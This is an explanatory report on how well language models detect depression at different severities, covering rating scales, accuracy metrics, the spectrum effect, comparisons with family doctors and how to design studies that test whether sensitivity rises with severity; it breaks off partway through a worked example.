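# Language-model detection of depression by clinical severity, and its use in triage

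## Depression severity and how a detector is scored

Depression is a common psychiatric disorder whose core symptoms are persistent low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure in ordinary activities. Some people keep working through an episode with an effort nobody else sees, while others can no longer eat properly, leave the house or look after themselves. Researchers have been testing whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can detect depression from what people say or write in interviews, phone calls, clinical notes and social media posts. Some researchers only try to detect whether a person is depressed. Others try to estimate how severe the depression is, partly because services with long waiting lists have to decide whom to see first.

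*The Clinical Global Impressions Scale* (Busner and Targum, 2007), a guide to rating severity for practising clinicians, describes a 38-year-old litigation lawyer who has been depressed for a month and thinks it is getting worse. She wakes too early, eats less, feels guilty and no longer enjoys her usual activities. She has wept several times in the past week without knowing why. She still works her normal hours. She had to fight back tears in an important meeting, but no one noticed. She denies any thoughts of suicide.

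A language model could read a transcript of the lawyer telling all this to a nurse and return a flag, a severity band or a number. A flag is a yes or no to whether she is depressed. A severity band is a named range on a depression scale, such as "moderate". A number is a score, such as 13 on a scale from 0 to 27. The number determines the band, and also the flag once someone has chosen a cut-off, the score at or above which a person counts as depressed. A flag can't be turned back into a number, and a model may get the lawyer's flag right while badly misjudging how ill she is.

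The number and the band matter most for triage, which means sorting people by how soon they need care and what kind. In mental health services, a nurse or another clinician usually does this from a phone call, a referral letter or a short assessment. The outcome may be an emergency response the same day, an urgent appointment within days, a place on a routine waiting list, or guided self-help. Under-triage sends someone to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage sends them to more urgent care than they need. Staff shortages make accurate triage more important. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on psychiatric interviews, quotes a figure that more than half of the US population lives in an area officially short of mental health professionals. Severity is only one input to triage, since a moderately depressed person can be in immediate danger.

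### What clinicians mean by severity

Clinicians judge the severity of depression by how many symptoms a person has, how intense they are, and how much they interfere with work, home life and relationships. The two main diagnostic manuals combine these criteria differently.

DSM-5, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association, lists nine symptoms of depression. A diagnosis requires at least five of them within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest (Tolentino and Schmidt, 2018, *DSM-5 Criteria and Depression Severity*). The other seven are changes in appetite or weight, sleep problems, physical agitation or slowing, fatigue, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and suicidal thoughts. The lawyer has five symptoms, the minimum for a diagnosis. DSM-5 grades an episode as mild, moderate or severe by the number of symptoms and the loss of function,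 according to the review *Effective management of depression in primary care*.

Under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, either more symptoms or more intense ones can make a depressive episode more severe. In a mild episode, no symptom is intense and the person has some trouble functioning, but not a great deal. According to the ICD-11 wording reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6A70.1 Single episode depressive disorder, moderate, without psychotic symptoms*, a moderate episode involves several marked symptoms or a large number of lesser ones, with considerable difficulty in several areas of life. In a severe episode, according to the text on World Of Taxonomy, many or most symptoms are marked, or a smaller number are intense, and the person has serious difficulty functioning in most areas.

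A person's symptoms and functioning can differ in severity. A Canadian treatment guideline, Lam, Kennedy and colleagues' *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (2024), uses whichever is worse, so depression with severe symptoms is graded as severe even if the person still goes to work every day. These grades don't reflect natural breaks in the population, since surveys find that the number of people declines smoothly as depressive symptoms increase.

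Tolentino and Schmidt also tested how well the presence or absence of DSM-5 symptoms alone predicts severity. From 782 outpatients at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro, they picked three matched groups of 46 people who were severely depressed, moderately depressed or not depressed according to the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. One statistical formula distinguished moderately depressed from non-depressed patients with 98% accuracy. A second distinguished severe from moderate depression with 72.7% accuracy, where chance would give 50%. Fatigue didn't help separate severe from moderate cases, because 43 of the 46 people in each group had it. Suicidal thoughts helped most, with 29 people in the severe group having them and 13 in the moderate group, followed by loss of interest.

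The study's design made depression easier to detect. Its comparison included no one with mild depression, and the moderate group averaged 17 Hamilton points above the non-depressed group but only 9 below the severe group. Even so, the result gives a reason to expect that a reader who learns little beyond which symptoms are present will find depression easier to detect than to grade.

### The scales and their bands

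A symptom count is a rough guide to severity, so researchers mostly use scales. The PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, scores each of the nine DSM symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The lawyer's five symptoms would add up to 5 if each bothered her on several days, 10 if on more than half the days, and 15 if nearly every day. Those totals fall in three different severity bands, so a transcript that names her symptoms but not their frequency isn't enough to place her in one.

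Many studies use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the question on suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) dropped that question in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* because they were working from old recordings and could not follow up a worrying answer. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) is a longer self-report scale with 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3. A trained interviewer scores the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). Its ten items include reported sadness, reduced sleep, inability to feel and suicidal thoughts. Each is scored from 0 to 6, with written descriptions at 0, 2, 4 and 6.

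| Band | PHQ-9 (0–27) | BDI-II (0–63) | MADRS (0–60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0–4 | 0–13 | 0–6 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 14–19 | 7–19 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 20–28 | 20–34 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 29–63 | 35–60 |

The PHQ-9 bands here follow Karlin and colleagues, the BDI-II bands follow *Does categorizing scale scores with cutoff points affect hypothesis-testing results?*, and the MADRS bands follow Kebe and colleagues. The severe band takes up more than half of the BDI-II's possible scores but under a third of the PHQ-9's. Studies often report a model's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its estimate and the true score. A four-point error spans most of a band on the PHQ-9 but less than a third of the mild or moderate band on the MADRS, so a model with that error can be coarse on the PHQ-9 and fairly precise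 on the MADRS. The scales can also put the same person in different bands.

On the Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale (CGI-S), a clinician gives a single overall rating instead of adding up item scores. The clinician considers everything known about the past seven days, including reports from relatives and case notes, and rates how ill the patient is compared with others who have the same condition. The grades run from 1 (not ill at all) through 4 (moderately ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Busner and Targum suggest a 4 for the lawyer. Her symptoms amount to major depression and might warrant medication, which rules out a lower grade, but she isn't a 5 because her work has barely suffered. They add that the seven grades have no universally accepted guidelines and that a clinician's judgement can override their suggestions.

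### How a language model produces a rating

The simplest method is zero-shot prompting, which means asking a general-purpose model to rate the text without showing it any rated examples. Kebe and colleagues included more in the prompt, giving 25 open-weight models the definition of each MADRS item, the descriptions of its grades and some annotated interview excerpts. They tested the models on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. When they requested a single total from the whole transcript, Qwen 2.5 72B had a mean absolute error of 5.53 points. The error fell to 3.80 when they asked for the ten items one at a time and added the scores themselves.

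Some models are trained to write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and others can be prompted to do so. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Depression Detection with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, had models go through four stages: describe the emotions in an interview, decide whether the person is depressed, list likely causes, then give a PHQ-8 score and a severity band. One pass therefore yields a flag, a score and a band, but a wrong flag at the second stage may well affect the score at the fourth. The staged prompt cut the error of QwQ-32b-preview from 4.23 to 3.55 PHQ-8 points. GPT-4o's error fell from 3.47 to 3.37, too small a change to mean much on 56 test interviews. Kebe and colleagues found that standard models with good definitions and examples did about as well as reasoning models. All these systems date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have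 appeared since.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on texts that already have a score. Karlin and colleagues tested a fine-tuned system on recorded calls between health-plan members and case managers. Its language component had learned from transcripts paired with PHQ scores, and a second component analyzed the sound of the voice. Together they produced a number, which the researchers then sorted into bands. The case manager had read the PHQ-9 aloud on each call, so annotators first cut that portion to keep the system from picking up the answers directly. Kebe and colleagues used MADRS interviews, so their models did read patients' answers to the scale's own questions, which is an easier task than estimating severity from ordinary conversation.

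Many studies use the same set of interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus-Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), in which volunteers talked to an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a hidden person. Each interview comes with the volunteer's PHQ-8 score. Teng and colleagues used an extended version, E-DAIC. By their count, 9 of its 275 interviews fall in the severe band, and only one of those is in the test portion. A model's success rate on severe depression in that test can therefore only be 0% or 100%. The PHQ-8 also omits suicidal thoughts, the symptom that best separated severe from moderate depression among Tolentino and Schmidt's patients.

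### Counting a detector's hits and misses

Researchers judge a flag by comparing it with a reference label, the score or band they treat as the truth. In a group of 100 people, for example, 20 might be depressed according to the reference label.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people the detector flags (here 16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-depressed people it does not flag (72 of 80, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are depressed (16 of 24, or 67%).

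Positive predictive value matters a lot to a clinic that acts on flags, and it depends heavily on what share of the group is depressed. When the same detector screens 1,000 people of whom only 50 are depressed, it flags 40 of the 50 but also 95 of the other 950, so the positive predictive value drops to 30%.

If the detector gives a numerical score, its users can move the cut-off. Lowering it in the group of 100 might catch 18 of the 20 depressed people but also flag 20 of the other 80. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 75%. Because sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off, studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which covers all cut-offs. Pairing each of the 20 depressed people with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the depressed person has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An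 AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A second cut-off, on the reference scale, determines who counts as depressed. On the PHQ-8 it is usually 10, the bottom of the moderate band, and most care pathways use the same cut-off, according to Karlin and colleagues. They also calculated the AUC with cut-offs of 5, 15 and 20. At 20, the system has to rank people with severe depression above everyone else, including people with moderately severe depression. That is much closer to what triage needs than detecting scores of 10 or more.

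With only one line, the table of 100 people doesn't separate the 20 depressed people by severity. The detector's sensitivity would be 80% whether the four people it missed had mild or severe depression.

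## What it means for detection to track severity

"Detection tracks severity" can mean that a detector misses fewer severe cases than mild ones, that its scores rank people correctly by severity, that it places people in the correct severity bands, or that its scores are approximately correct. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

### Four claims and how they come apart

Band-specific sensitivity is the share of people in one true severity band whom the detector flags as depressed. Rising sensitivity means that this share increases from each band to the next more severe one.

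A model ranks people well by severity if the more severely depressed of two people usually gets the higher score. Researchers can measure the share of such pairs that the model orders correctly, which would be 50% by guessing. They can also calculate the AUC at several cut-offs along the scale, as Karlin and colleagues did.

Correct banding requires high class recall in every severity band. Class recall is the share of people truly in a band whom the model places in that band. It has to be high in each one because a good overall average may come almost entirely from the largest band. Correct size means that estimated scores are close to reference scores along the whole scale, with a small average error in each band and no band where the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

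Three invented detectors, each estimating the PHQ-9 scores of the same four people, show how these properties separate.

| | Mild (true score 9) | Moderate (14) | Moderately severe (19) | Severe (24) | Mean absolute error | Correct bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 1.0 | 1 of 4 |
| Detector B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 27 | 3.75 | 4 of 4 |
| Detector C | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 5.0 | 1 of 4 |

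All three detectors rank the four people perfectly. Detector A's scores are all within one point of the true scores, but it puts three people in the wrong band because their true scores are just below a boundary. Detector B puts everyone in the right band, even though its error is nearly four times as large. Detector C would help a clinic decide whom to call first, but it rates everyone as moderate. With a cut-off of 10, detectors A and C flag all four people, so their sensitivity doesn't rise with severity.

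Sensitivity can also rise with severity even when the detector ranks severe cases below moderate ones. A detector might flag 7 of 10 people with moderate depression, giving each flagged person a score of 16, and 9 of 10 people with severe depression, giving each flagged person a score of 12. Its sensitivity would rise from 70% to 90%, but a clinic that saw flagged people in order from highest score to lowest would see all seven moderate cases before the first severe one.

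Real models have similar gaps. The model in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) estimated PHQ-9 scores from people's conversations with a mental health chatbot. It ranked people fairly well, with an AUC above 0.80 at every cut-off from 3 to 24. But its mean absolute error was 4.22 points when rare scores counted as much as common ones, which is most of the width of a PHQ-9 band. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025), a zero-shot model that sorted social media users' posts into four severity levels often failed to reflect even the order of the levels. The best trained classifier in the same comparison reached 58% accuracy.

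### DeepSeek-V3 on 219 interview records

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, Xian, Ni and Wang (2025) asked "whether detection sensitivity scales with clinical urgency". They tested DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, on 219 records of English interviews with PHQ-8 labels. In the prompt, they listed the possible labels and asked the model to give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

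When classifying people as either depressed or not depressed, the model had an AUC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.87. The table below gives its results for each severity band. The last two rows are calculated from the number of people in each band and the 94 people who weren't depressed.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the band | 82 | 25 | 18 |
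| AUC against everyone else | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Class recall | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reported accuracy | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Share of people outside the band | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| AUC of a perfect severity score | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek-V3's 92% accuracy for severe depression matches what a program would score if it never used that label, because 201 of the 219 people did not have severe depression. Its accuracies for the mild and moderate bands are just as close to what a program that never used those labels would score. DeepSeek-V3 put about one of the 82 mild cases in the mild band, and none of the 43 moderate and severe cases in the correct band. Xian and colleagues suspected that the high accuracies came from the small number of people in those bands.

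A model can have an AUC of 0.77 for a severity band and still correctly place nobody in it, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. Suppose it gives every severely depressed person a 20% probability of "severe" and everyone else 10%. The ranking is perfect, but the model never picks "severe" because another label always has a higher probability.

The rise in AUC from mild to severe is hard to interpret because even a perfect severity score would show one. Such a score would rank the 82 mild cases above the 94 people without depression and below the 43 moderate and severe cases. If each mild case were paired with each person outside the mild band, the mild case would have the higher score in 94 of every 137 pairs, which is an AUC of only 0.69. The same score would have an AUC of 0.91 for the moderate band and 1.00 for the severe band.

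DeepSeek-V3 gave a separate probability for each label. The probability of "mild" can in principle be highest for people in the middle of the scale, which could let the model exceed 0.69. The 0.61 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model was poor at recognising mild depression or was estimating overall severity reasonably well. Comparing everyone above a cut-off with everyone below it avoids this problem.

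The AUC for severe depression is easier to interpret because no severity band lies above it, but nearly half of the people in that comparison weren't depressed. A score that always ranked severe cases above non-depressed people, but ranked severe and milder cases at random, would have an AUC of 0.73. DeepSeek-V3's 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that it could pick out the severe cases among depressed people, which is the harder part of triage.

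Answering the question about sensitivity and urgency requires the detection sensitivity for each severity band, but the text and tables give only the overall figure, 0.59 for all 125 depressed people. That means about 74 of them were flagged. From the total alone, these could be all 43 moderate and severe cases plus 31 of the 82 mild ones (38%), or 74 mild cases (90%) and no moderate or severe ones.

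### Why sensitivity nearly always rises

If Xian and colleagues had split the figure by severity, they would probably have found that sensitivity was higher in more severe cases, because this is true of almost any detector that works at all. A simple threshold model shows why.

Let S be a person's true PHQ-9 score. The detector's internal score is bS plus random noise, where b is how much the internal score rises for each extra PHQ-9 point. The noise covers everything unrelated to severity, such as how talkative someone is or what the interviewer asked. It follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The detector flags anyone whose internal score is above t.

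It therefore flags a person with severity S whenever the noise is greater than t − bS. The probability of that, which is the sensitivity at severity S, is

Φ((bS − t)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If b is above zero, a higher S makes the expression inside Φ larger, and Φ rises with it. Sensitivity then goes up with severity however small b is.

The next table compares a detector that responds strongly to severity with one that barely responds. In both, σ is 1 and t is set so that each detector flags half of the people who score 12.

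| | Flagged at score 7 | At 12 | At 17 | At 22 | Chance that a person scoring 22 outranks one scoring 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.15, t = 1.8 | 23% | 50% | 77% | 93% | 86% |
| b = 0.02, t = 0.24 | 46% | 50% | 54% | 58% | 56% |

Sensitivity rises in both rows, but a clinic that used the weaker detector to order its waiting list would do little better than ordering it at random. How steeply sensitivity rises is much more informative than whether it rises, although both are hard to measure in small studies. The model also does not constrain the size of the scores. Estimates compressed toward the middle of the scale still have a positive b, so sensitivity can rise with severity even when the estimates understate every severe case.

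There are exceptions. Sensitivity is flat if the cut-off is so low that the detector flags nearly everyone, or so high that it flags almost no one. The value of b may also change along the scale. Some severely depressed people say very little, which could lower their scores where they should be highest. Clinicians would need to know if sensitivity fell in the top band, but a single figure for all depressed people would probably hide it.

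The cut-off for flagging someone as depressed can matter as much as how well a model ranks people by likelihood of depression. On the same English interviews, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 separated depressed from non-depressed people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.82. They differed mainly in how readily they flagged someone. GPT-4o-mini caught only 34% of the depressed people, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-R1, but it also raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 0.97 against 0.83.

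### The spectrum effect

A detector that finds severe cases more easily will have higher overall sensitivity in a study where more of the depressed people are severe cases. The stronger detector in the table illustrates this if we count only people scoring 10 or more as depressed and treat scores of 12, 17 and 22 as typical of the top three bands. In a family practice where 70% of the depressed patients are moderate cases, 20% moderately severe and 10% severe, its overall sensitivity would be about 60%. In a hospital clinic with a split of 20%, 30% and 50%, the same detector's sensitivity would be about 80%.

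Diagnostic researchers call this the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace the idea to a 1978 paper in which Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Many researchers still call it "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because some variation between groups of patients is inherent in testing. When a disease lies on a continuum, people close to the diagnostic cut-off are the most likely to get the wrong result, so a test's accuracy depends on how many of them are in the sample.

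In simulations where 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when the underlying trait varied smoothly across the population. Sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99% when most people were either clearly healthy or clearly ill. Researchers can create the second situation by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community.

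Something like this may have happened in the other half of Xian and colleagues' study, which used Chinese interviews with 26 patients who had major depressive disorder and 52 healthy volunteers. DeepSeek-V3 identified every patient and had an AUC of 0.98. In the English records, where two-thirds of the people counted as depressed had only mild depression, it identified 59% and had an AUC of 0.83. The mix of cases may not account for the whole gap, because the language and interview style also differed, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model detects depression better in Chinese.

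The symptom scores of people without depression also affect the detector's specificity. The detector with b = 0.15 flags about 7% of people with a PHQ-9 score of 2 and 23% of people with a score of 7. Its specificity is 93% if everyone in the non-depressed group scores around 2, but 85% if half of them score around 7 and the rest around 2.

These differences affect how likely a flagged person is to be depressed. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of depression. It is about 12 for the mix of hospital cases and healthy volunteers, and about 4 for the family-practice mix, which includes many mildly unwell patients. If one person in five is depressed, a flag raises the probability to 75% with a ratio of 12, but only to 50% with a ratio of 4. A family doctor who relied on the hospital figures would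 overestimate the chance that a flagged patient is depressed.

Higher sensitivity in a sicker group doesn't guarantee that a positive result is more informative. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, used data from 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests. The smear caught 70% of abnormalities in routine screening and 93% in referral clinics, where doctors had already seen something suspicious. But specificity was 94% in screening and only 60% in the clinics, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result fell from 12.3 to 2.3. Elie and Coste reserve the word "bias" for cases like this, where the likelihood ratio changes along with sensitivity or specificity.

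The usual size of the effect is less certain. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analyzed 6,909 accuracy studies of many kinds of medical test. In the quarter of studies where the disease was most common, the odds of catching a case were 1.47 times those in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. At those ratios, a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity where the disease is rare would have roughly 69% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it is common.

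Prevalence is only a stand-in for severity, though. In an earlier analysis, *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (2013), Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues found that accuracy shifted by up to 40 percentage points within a single review, but sensitivity did not shift in a consistent direction. Murad and colleagues suggest that earlier analyses like this one were too small to detect a consistent direction. They recommend reporting accuracy separately by severity where severity varies a lot. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews behind their data had discussed the spectrum effect.

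### How doctors compare

Family doctors also recognise severe depression more often than mild depression. *Dimensional perspective on the recognition of depressive symptoms in primary care* (Thompson, Ostler and colleagues, 2001) studied 18,414 consultations in Hampshire, England. Patients filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression scale in the waiting room, and the doctors then rated each patient's depression without seeing the questionnaire. The scale's depression part runs from 0 to 21, and a score of 8 or more suggests possible depression.

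The published counts give recognition rates of 27% for patients scoring 8–10, 45% for those scoring 11–14 and 69% for those scoring 15 or more. Recognition rose with score except at 19–21, where there were few patients. Thompson and colleagues fitted the data with a logistic curve, which has almost the same shape as the threshold model's curve.

The recognition rate also depends on the cut-off score used to define a case. In the same consultations, the doctors recognised 35% of cases with the usual cut-off of 8 and 69% with a cut-off of 15. Nearly three-quarters of the patients they missed at the lower cut-off had scores of 8–10. A third of the missed patients were only one point above the cut-off, and some of those may not have been depressed, since questionnaire scores can be wrong. Errors in the reference label are therefore another reason for sensitivity to be lower among mild cases.

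At every level of depression, doctors were more likely to recognise it in patients who were also very anxious, and depression and anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.60. A language model that detected general distress rather than depression could therefore also show higher sensitivity as depression became more severe. Researchers could check for this by comparing people with similar anxiety scores.

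Pooled results from many studies match the Hampshire pattern. Mitchell, Rao and Vaze (2011), in *Can general practitioners identify people with distress and mild depression?*, found nine studies that reported on mild depression. Doctors recognised 33.8% of mild cases, a significantly lower share than for moderate to severe depression, and correctly ruled out depression in 80.6% of people who didn't have it. For depression of all severities, Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009), in *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, found that doctors recognised 50.1% of cases and correctly ruled out depression in 81.3% of people without it.

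DeepSeek-V3's 59% and 87% on the English interviews look better than those figures, but the spectrum effect makes the two sets a poor basis for choosing between doctors and the model. The doctors were seeing ordinary patients, many of whom had come about something else, while the model was tested on interviews from a different population with its own mix of severity. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same people and report the results for each severity band.

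Doctors' recognition of depression also varies widely between countries. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*, a review of low- and middle-income countries, covers 12 country-level reports. Clinicians detected no cases in four of them and fewer than 12% of cases in another five. When detection is that rare, sensitivity cannot rise much between mild and moderate depression, so the British pattern may not hold in those countries.

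Most of this research measures only whether doctors recognised depression. *General practitioners' self-perceived ability to recognize severity of common mental disorders* (Olssøn, Mykletun and Dahl, 2006) tested whether doctors' severity ratings followed the patients' own. Forty Norwegian doctors rated 724 patients on a six-grade version of the CGI-S, and the patients filled in a depression questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This suggests that the doctors ranked patients moderately well by severity, but they may still have rated them too high or too low, since a doctor who rated every patient one grade too low could have a correlation of 1. Just over half of the doctors considered themselves "rather good" at recognising depression, but their ratings were not significantly closer to the patients' own than those of their less confident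 colleagues.

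## How to test whether sensitivity rises with severity

Thompson and colleagues counted how many patients at each questionnaire score family doctors had recognised as depressed, which let them show that the doctors recognised more of the sicker patients. A study of a language model needs the same kind of table, with the number of people in each severity band and the number the model flagged. The table's reliability depends on choices the researchers make before they see any results, and on whether they have enough severely depressed people.

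### Decide who counts as depressed

A PHQ-8 score of 10 or higher usually counts as depression. Some researchers, including Xian and colleagues, also count mild scores (5–9) as depression. That choice alone can make sensitivity rise with severity.

Sensitivity can rise with severity simply because the detector's cut-off is higher than the one used to define depression. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) reports that the E-DAIC interviews include 122 people with minimal symptoms, 67 with mild, 43 with moderate, 33 with moderately severe and 10 with severe depression. A hypothetical detector that reproduced everyone's PHQ-8 score exactly and flagged scores of 10 or more would flag the 86 people in the top three bands. If depression is defined as a score of 10 or more, the detector's sensitivity is 100% in each of those bands.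 If depression is defined as a score of 5 or more, the same detector flags 86 of 153 depressed people, so its overall sensitivity is 56%, with 0% in the mild band and 100% in the three above it.

Researchers should use the same cut-off for the flag and the reference label, and leave people who score below it out of the severity trend. The share of people scoring 5–9 who are flagged is still worth reporting, but as part of specificity.

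They should also work from the scores, because the interviews' yes/no labels are unreliable near the boundary. The paper that introduced DAIC-WOZ didn't specify how its yes/no label follows from the score. Some later studies count scores above 9 as depression and others only scores above 10, so their results aren't directly comparable, as *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) points out. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) still uses "above 10". The severity table in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) lists 20 people in E-DAIC with scores of 10 or more as non-depressed, including two who scored 15 or more. E-DAIC's test set has 17 depressed people by label and 21 by score.

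### Fix the detector before the test

A cut-off chosen after seeing the results will partly fit chance patterns in the sample. This makes a test look better than it is, especially in small studies, according to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

A language model's results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models of up to 21 billion parameters with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules, and ran the resulting 880 versions on 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But in a group of 100 people with 30 depressed, the Qwen version would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and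 miss one. Because the Mistral version already catches nearly everyone with depression, its sensitivity can hardly rise with severity, whereas the Qwen version's can. A researcher who chose between them after the test could therefore report either a rise or no change. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Lin's models answered without writing out any reasoning, and stronger ones may be more consistent. It is safer to record the model version, prompt, scoring rule and cut-off before the test, and to treat any later change as a new detector.

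The cut-off should be set using people who aren't in the test. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, asked gpt-oss-120b for each E-DAIC participant's probability of depression, then set the cut-off for each person using only the other 274. The best cut-off was about 0.15, far below the obvious choice of 0.5. With it, the model correctly identified 58 of the 86 depressed people (67%) and 138 of the 189 others (73%). A clinic can do something similar with a small sample. In Lin's study, 40 people with known scores were enough to raise the average accuracy of reasonably good versions from 61% to 75%.

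Each person should contribute one output. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, counted between 38 and 190 utterances per participant in E-DAIC, with a median of 80. If a study scored every utterance as a separate case, two severely depressed people would count as about 160 cases, and the results would look far more precise than they are. The plan should include the rule for combining utterances or repeated runs of the same model.

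The test also needs a rule for missing answers, because a model may refuse to rate someone or return something unusable. Pavlou and colleagues describe a conservative approach that counts such a result as a miss if the person has the condition and as a false alarm if not. Excluding these people instead could remove the severe cases who said too little to rate.

People in every severity band should come from the same setting. If the moderate cases come from a community survey and the severe ones from a hospital, they differ in more than severity, and a model may pick up on how hospital patients talk about treatment. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 accuracy studies, which found that studies recruiting patients and healthy people separately overestimated performance threefold.

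### How many people each band needs

Suppose a model flags all 18 people in the severe band, which is how many Xian and colleagues had. Its sensitivity in the sample is 100%, but its true sensitivity could be a good deal lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the count. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval, which Elie and Coste used for the smear test. If p is the observed sensitivity, n the number of people and z = 1.96, the interval is

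(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the model flags all n people with severe depression, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is n/(n + 3.84). For 18 people, that is 18/21.84, or 82%, so a model that flags all 18 could still miss nearly one in five severe cases.

The E-DAIC test portion has far fewer people. Teng and colleagues list 26, 15, 8, 6 and 1 in its five severity bands, from minimal to severe, but these figures repeat their validation column. Subtracting their training and validation counts from those for the whole corpus gives the correct test counts, which match Tang and colleagues' counts for the top two bands.

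| Band | People in the test portion | People in the whole corpus | Lower bound if all flagged, test portion | Lower bound if all flagged, whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19 | 122 | – | – |
| Mild | 16 | 67 | – | – |
| Moderate | 9 | 43 | 70% | 92% |
| Moderately severe | 10 | 33 | 72% | 90% |
| Severe | 2 | 10 | 34% | 72% |

With only two severe cases, a system could detect both and still miss most severe cases in wider use. Pooling all 21 depressed people doesn't make the estimate much more precise. Tang and colleagues trained a system on the transcripts, audio and video of these interviews, and it flagged 11 of the 21, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 32% to 72%.

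Rankings of models on this test portion are unstable for the same reason. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 configurations. The one that did best in cross-validation on the other 219 people came 20th on the official test. The configuration that came first on the official test was 41st in cross-validation, and it stayed first in only 32% of random resamples of the test participants. A zero-shot model needs no training portion, so researchers can test it on all 275 people, but only ten of them are severe cases.

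The formulas also work in reverse, for planning. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin m, a band needs about z²p(1 − p)/m² people. For 90% to within 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 people with severe depression. Finding a difference between two bands takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each band needs about

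7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. That is about 200 per band to tell 80% from 90%, and about 680 per band to tell 85% from 90%.

With E-DAIC's mix of severity, finding 138 severe cases would take about 3,800 interviews. Researchers can do fewer interviews if they first give a questionnaire to a large group, then interview similar numbers from each severity band, chosen at random within the band. This design gives valid estimates of sensitivity within each band, but researchers have to reweight overall sensitivity and positive predictive value because the sample no longer has the clinic's mix of patients.

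### Test the trend

An invented study of 200 depressed people shows how the analysis works.

| Band | People | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 65 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Moderately severe | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Severe | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71–93% |

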